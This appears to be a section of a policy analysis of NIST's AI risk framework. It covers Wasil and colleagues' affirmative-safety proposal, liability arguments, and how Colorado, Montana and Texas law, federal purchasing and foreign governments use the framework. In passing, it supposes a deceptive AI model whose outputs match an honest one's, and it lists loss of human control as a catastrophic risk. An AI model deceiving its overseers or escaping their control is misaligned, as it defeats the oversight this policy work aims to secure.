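In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that regulators set the thresholds for acceptable risk, review the evidence and decide whether a developer is managing its risks well enough. They "agree strongly" with NIST's passage on stopping development and credit the framework with providing a common language for risk. But they object that companies are free to ignore it and that it sets no acceptable level of risk.

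Under their proposal, the developer of a high-risk system has to show that its activities keep each type of risk below a set limit. They offered some figures as illustrations:

| Risk | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled biological weapons, major cyberattacks, widespread loss of control | 1 in 100,000 |
| Major harm from misinformation, widespread increases in discrimination | 1 in 10,000 |
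| Economic shock, extreme concentration of power | 1 in 1,000 |

Nuclear regulation is one of their models. American reactor designers have to show that a reactor's core is expected to be damaged less than once in 10,000 years.

In the example above, the limit for biological weapons happens to equal the point at which the order switches. A developer that estimated the chance of an epidemic at 1 in 10,000 could not release the system, but one that estimated it at 1 in a million could. More importantly, the rule settles a case that NIST's framework leaves open, in which a developer can say only that the probability is somewhere between the two. That developer could not release the system either, because the burden of proof is on the developer.

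However, a limit is only as useful as the evidence about whether a developer has met it. Wasil and colleagues suggested several kinds of evidence, including how a model behaves, what happens inside it and how its developer trained it. In one test, a developer would have to tell an honest model from a deceptive one when their outputs are identical, using only tools that examine their internal workings. They acknowledged that this was far off in 2024, since research on models' internal mechanisms had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully support a safety case, and nobody knew how to guarantee that a powerful model would report its beliefs accurately.

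With the methods of 2024, a developer could probably not have proved that its system met a limit of 1 in 100,000, so a regulator would have had to block the system or accept weaker evidence. Supporters of the proposal might be content with blocking it, but the decision would then depend mainly on who bears the burden of proof and little on the exact number. The illustrative figures also leave unclear whether the limit applies to each model or to all models together, which would be much stricter, and whether it covers a year or a model's lifetime.

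The proposal covers only advanced systems that could endanger society, so it does not really compete with NIST's framework. It would make little sense to require a retailer to prove that its CV tool poses no such danger.

Some developers had written their own triggers by then. Wasil and colleagues describe Anthropic's policy of September 2023, in which the company committed not to develop models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse until its security was good enough that attackers other than governments would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This policy is more specific than NIST's passage because it names both a dangerous level of capability and a condition for going ahead. But it left the company to judge its own compliance, whereas Wasil and colleagues wanted government officials to check such standards.

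### The Generative AI Profile and the threat of liability

Two risk areas in NIST's Generative AI Profile, help with weapons of mass destruction and information security, bear directly on extreme risks. The profile does not list loss of human control over AI systems. It also omits economic shock and extreme concentration of power, which *Affirmative safety* includes. The human-AI configuration area comes closest to loss of control, but it concerns over-reliance on a system, which is different from a system escaping human control.

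The profile also adds a practical step to the stopping rule. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that one of the profile's suggested actions is to "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system that poses unacceptable risk. A company with such a plan has at least decided in advance who can stop a project and how. But neither the rule nor the suggested action defines what level of risk is unacceptable.

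Kierans and colleagues argue that this voluntary guidance already has some legal force. American courts can find a company negligent for failing to take reasonable care, even if its whole industry behaves the same way. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner had breached the duty of care because the tug had no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly lacked one, but a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues expect courts to regard NIST's recommendations as reasonable precautions too. A frontier developer without a plan to halt would then be liable for damage that resulted from not having one. They believed in 2025 that many developers had no such plan, or at least no public one.

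The argument is plausible for writing a plan to halt, which costs a company little. It is weaker for the decision to use the plan, because halting could cost far more and NIST gives courts no threshold for judging that decision. Courts also usually act after the harm has happened.

The same paper recommends six improvements to the framework, based on experience in the nuclear industry. It blames the Fukushima disaster of 2011 partly on a culture in which organisations followed formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts. The next version of the framework should therefore:

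- describe how to document active work on safety problems, and not only compliance
- give guidance on avoiding the kind of "strategic overlooking" that preceded Fukushima
- define roles and processes that prevent over-reliance on automated decisions about risk
- provide detailed templates for governance that show an organisation is learning
- require organisations to document trade-offs between risks, with their reasons
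- require them to include diverse expertise and the views of people with a stake in the outcome

In the epidemic example, several of the six improvements would help. The developer could not quietly leave out the risk it was unable to measure. It would have to write down why it chose to fix the medical flaw first, and an outside expert might challenge an estimate of 1 in a million. But the developer could do all of this and still release the system, because none of the improvements sets a limit or gives anyone else the power to block the release.

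For enforcement, Kierans and colleagues suggest certification by a federal body. They accept that making this mandatory would be politically difficult, so they propose an incentive modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. A similar cap could reward AI developers that adopt rigorous safety standards. But it would also reduce what companies pay for the largest disasters they cause, so the scheme would reduce catastrophic risk only if the certifier's standards were strict enough to compensate.

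## How have laws, purchasing rules and other countries used it?

State laws have given NIST's framework some legal weight, though less than short summaries of those laws suggest. Colorado wrote the framework into a duty and a legal defence in 2024, then repealed both before they took effect. Montana requires some operators of critical infrastructure to consider it. In Texas, following NIST's Generative AI Profile helps a company in court only if the company discovers the violation itself. Federal agencies and foreign governments have mostly used the framework as a reference.

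### Colorado's duty and its defence

A 2024 Colorado law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205*, targeted discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. The law relied on NIST's framework in two places, with different terms in each.

The first was a duty on deployers to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the latest version of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognised framework at least as strict as the Act. The attorney general could designate further frameworks. What counted as reasonable also depended on the deployer's size, its systems and the sensitivity of its data. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt.

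If the retailer in the hiring example had operated in Colorado, much of the file it built under NIST's four functions would have been useful under the Act. But the Act went further than the framework. The retailer would have had to assess the tool's impact at least once a year and tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that it had caused discrimination. The attorney general's office could also have demanded the retailer's risk policy and impact assessments, and then asked why the retailer chose a limit of 80%. NIST's framework doesn't require anyone outside the company to ask that.

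The second was a legal defence, for which a company had to meet three conditions:

- It discovered the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review.
- It cured the violation.
- It otherwise complied with a risk management framework.

For the third condition, the Act named the AI RMF *and* ISO/IEC 42001, where the duty had said "or". A retailer that used only NIST's framework could therefore have cited it to justify its programme, but to use the defence it would probably have needed either to add the ISO standard or to follow another recognised or designated framework. The company had to prove that it met the defence's conditions. The defence covered only actions by the attorney general, so it would not have helped against a rejected applicant who sued under ordinary discrimination law.

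HR Dive summarised the defence as available to deployers that discover and cure violations "or" otherwise comply with a recognised framework, but the Act required both. A retailer that followed the framework but never noticed its tool's bias would have had no defence, because it had not found and fixed the problem.

No court ever had to interpret these provisions. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original Act's start date of 30 June, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Polis had complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the first Act. Industry also strongly opposed it, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block enforcement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing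 Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also cites wider concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. These objections were to the Act's burdens and don't show that anyone in Colorado thought NIST's framework was a bad benchmark.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It does not require a risk programme, offers no defence for following a framework and does not mention NIST. A retailer that uses a tool to score CVs will have to tell applicants about it beforehand and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain the tool's role. Rejected applicants can ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, where that is commercially reasonable.

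The 2024 Act gave individuals similar rights. Most of what the legislature removed concerned how companies manage risk internally, which is the subject of NIST's framework. The framework is therefore of little use in a law based on notices and appeals.

### Montana's duty to consider it

*Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system*, a two-sentence provision in the Montana Code Annotated (2025), requires a deployer whose AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility to develop a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must consider the guidance in the latest version of NIST's framework, an ISO/IEC standard or another recognised framework. The provision is part of an Act mainly meant to limit government restrictions on computing.

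"Considers" is a weak requirement, so a power company could read the framework, reject most of its suggestions for good reasons and still comply, as long as the resulting policy was reasonable. It could also choose a different framework, since they are alternatives. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough on its own.

The timing is stranger, because the deployer has to develop its policy after deploying the system, while NIST's Map and Measure functions are most useful before, when the company can still decide not to deploy. The section also refers to "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a misprint for 42001. This probably does no harm, since ISO/IEC 42001 would qualify as another recognised framework anyway.

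Montana has the clearest example of a state duty that names the AI RMF itself and that the legislature has not repealed. The duty requires a company to take the framework into account, which NIST cannot require, but it does not make the framework's 72 outcomes mandatory.

### What the Texas defence covers

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, prohibits particular conduct, such as deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but creates no general duty to manage AI risk. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent, so the gap between men and women that the retailer found in its hiring tool would not by itself break this law.

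NIST appears in section 552.105(e), which lists circumstances in which a court may not find a defendant liable. One is that somebody else misused the defendant's system. The others all require the defendant to have discovered the violation, by one of four routes:

- feedback from a developer, deployer or other person who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including adversarial testing
- following guidelines set by state agencies
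- an internal review process, *if* the defendant substantially complies with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework

Compliance is a condition of the fourth route only, and it is no defence by itself.

Suppose a large landlord in Texas uses a language model to rank rental applications and follows the profile carefully. Suppose also that one of its managers deliberately configures the model to mark down applicants from a particular country, and that a court would attribute the manager's intent to the landlord. If the landlord's own review uncovers this, it has a defence. If a rejected applicant complains first, and the attorney general investigates and notifies the landlord, following the profile doesn't protect the landlord because it didn't discover the violation itself.

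| How the violation comes to light | Landlord follows the profile | Landlord follows no framework |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord's internal review | Defence | No defence by this route |
| Landlord's adversarial testing | Defence | Defence |
| Attorney general's investigation | No defence from compliance | No defence |

The second row matters as much as the third, because a landlord that has never read the profile can use the defence if its testing finds the problem. The Act doesn't define where testing ends and internal review begins, so a company without a framework would have an incentive to describe its review as a test.

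In the third case, the landlord can still avoid a lawsuit without relying on NIST's framework. The attorney general must give notice and wait 60 days, and cannot sue if the landlord cures the violation in that time, documents how, and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that a court considers uncurable. A continuing violation can add as much as $40,000 a day.

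The landlord's paperwork would help indirectly. The attorney general can demand information about a system's purpose, performance metrics, known limitations and safeguards after deployment, and a company that had worked through the framework's Map and Measure functions should have most of that ready. The company might also find the problem sooner, which is probably the profile's main practical benefit under this law.

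Colorado's defence required a company to cure the violation, but section 552.105(e) requires only that it discover the violation. Read literally, the section would protect a landlord that found the biased setting and left it in place. A court might well reject that reading, since elsewhere the Act penalises people who fail to cure. A defendant could also argue that the attorney general's notice counts as "feedback" from a person who believes a violation has occurred. Courts probably won't accept that argument, because it would give every defendant a defence as soon as the notice arrived.

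It is also unclear what complying "substantially" with the profile means, since its actions are only suggestions. A company could reasonably skip actions that don't apply to it, but the Act gives no test for how many or which ones it may skip. The profile covers only generative AI, while the Act covers AI systems generally. A company with an ordinary scoring model would do better to rely on the AI RMF itself, which the section does not name but which should qualify as another recognised framework.

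### What happens when NIST revises the text

All three states wrote their laws to follow the current edition. Colorado's 2024 Act and Montana's provision refer to the "latest version" of the AI RMF, and the Texas Act refers to the "most recent version" of the profile. As of December 2026, the current AI RMF is still the January 2023 text, and the current profile is the July 2024 text. When NIST publishes a final revision, the reference will apply to the new text without a vote in either remaining state.

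This is useful because a law that named version 1.0 would gradually tie companies to outdated guidance. But it also lets federal officials change what a state law refers to. If NIST removes the passages the White House objects to, a Montana power company will no longer have to consider them. The effect would have been greater in Colorado, whose Act was specifically about discrimination, although the legislature had let the attorney general designate other frameworks, which could have softened the change.

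The revision may have no immediate effect in Texas. The White House ordered changes only to the framework, so the July 2024 profile could remain the most recent version after NIST replaces the framework. If NIST renumbers or deletes subcategories that the profile uses, Texas companies would have to follow a profile that refers to provisions of the old framework, or switch to another recognised framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001.

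The laws also leave the timing unclear. A company might comply with the current profile in March, NIST might issue a new one in April, and the company's review might find a violation in May. The Texas Act has no transition period and does not specify whether compliance is judged as of the violation, its discovery or the lawsuit. In Montana, it is unclear whether a company that has already written its policy has to reopen it. A cautious company would keep dated records of which version it used and plan to update soon after NIST publishes a final text. A draft for comment would probably not count as the latest version, since NIST may still change it.

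The switch to "super intelligence" could also cause problems. NIST numbered its November draft on attacks against AI systems SP 2400-102, though the previous edition was NIST AI 100-2. If NIST makes similar changes to the AI RMF, which is NIST AI 100-1, the states will be citing a title that NIST no longer uses. A court would most likely treat the renamed document as the successor, but a legislature could remove the doubt by adding "or any successor" to the law.

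### Federal and state purchasing

A government can promote a voluntary framework without regulating anyone, by asking for it when it buys AI. The Biden administration took some steps towards this. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told NIST to write a companion to the framework on generative AI, which became the profile, and called for guidance to federal agencies on their own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued that guidance in March 2024. It set mandatory minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, but only encouraged agencies to draw on NIST's framework for further good practice.

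President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. In April 2025 OMB replaced the earlier guidance with two memos, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. For "high-impact" AI, agencies must take steps such as testing before deployment, impact assessments and continuing monitoring. These steps resemble parts of Map, Measure and Manage, but they are mandatory because OMB ordered them. Neither memo appears to require government vendors to follow the AI RMF.

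*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* says agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the framework as "an expected baseline". That is plausible, since purchasing officers can find plenty of questions for vendors in NIST's documents. Such an expectation could influence vendors that want government work, but it is weaker than a rule and hard to check. Nobody certifies compliance with the AI RMF, so a vendor can only describe what it does. Accredited bodies do issue certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, according to the same paper, and these typically last three years, with annual surveillance audits. A buyer who wants outside evidence may therefore prefer the ISO standard, even though a certificate covers the vendor's management system and doesn't show that a particular product is safe.

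In September 2023, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to write guidelines for buying and using generative AI, and told them to build on NIST's framework and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The state issued the guidelines in March 2024. NIST's framework influenced the rules that state buyers follow, but a vendor's obligations come from California's rules and the vendor's contract.

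Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act in November 2023, and a House version followed in January 2024. The bill would have required federal agencies to use the framework and provided for contract language extending some of the framework's practices to suppliers. Neither version became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. The bill would have partly addressed EPIC's complaint that ignoring the framework has no consequences, at least for companies that sell to the government. Agencies would still have set their own risk tolerances.

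### Bank supervision

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework for bank examiners that looks similar to NIST's in places. Under it, banks should identify, measure, monitor and control the risks that AI adds. It has components on governance, testing and third parties.

That similarity is poor evidence of influence, since bank supervisors used this vocabulary long before NIST wrote about AI. The executive summary of the OCC's framework refers to the OCC's own guidance on model risk, the statutory definition of AI and the September executive order on "super intelligence", but not to NIST. The OCC (2026) had updated the model-risk guidance in April with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. That guidance's principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the November framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems.

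Even if the OCC's document had cited NIST, that would not have made NIST's framework binding. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the document sets no enforceable standards and no new expectations for banks. It describes what examiners might look at. The Treasury's voluntary adaptation of February 2026 gives NIST's framework a more direct route into finance.

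### Uptake abroad

Most of the evidence from other countries consists of crosswalks, which are documents that compare one framework with another. In October 2023 NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published one between the AI RMF and AI Verify, Singapore's framework and toolkit for testing AI systems. In 2024 NIST and Japanese officials did the same for Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. The crosswalks show that each government took the other's document seriously, but Singapore and Japan kept their own frameworks, so neither counts as having adopted NIST's.

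The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 is also a comparison, though the two documents have different purposes. A company can use NIST's framework to think through a product's risks and the ISO standard to show an auditor that it has a working management system. The crosswalk does not make work done under one document count as certification under the other.

The EU and the US published a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management in December 2022, a month before version 1.0 of the framework. They planned to develop shared terms, cooperate on international standards and track AI risks together. Each side could potentially influence the other, but the roadmap committed neither to the other's rules.

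NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from a 2019 recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, so the influence between the two ran largely towards NIST. Colorado's 2024 Act and the Texas Act both cite NIST's framework but do not take their basic definition of AI from it. They define AI as a system that "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs, closely following the OECD's revised definition of 2023.

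Unlike NIST's framework, the EU's AI Act is binding law, and a developer's duties under it depend largely on whether its product's intended use is on a list of high-risk uses. Recruitment is on the list, so the vendor of the retailer's CV tool would generally face the high-risk rules in the EU, whatever risk level it had calculated under the framework's Map and Measure functions. Those rules include risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. The EU has postponed them for listed uses until 2 December 2027.

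To show compliance, developers can follow European standards written for the Act by the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once the EU has published the reference to such a standard, a system that meets the standard is presumed to satisfy the requirements it covers. Following NIST's framework doesn't create that presumption, and neither does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by itself. The vendor could reuse its test results and risk records from NIST's process, but it would still have to show that they satisfy each requirement of European law.
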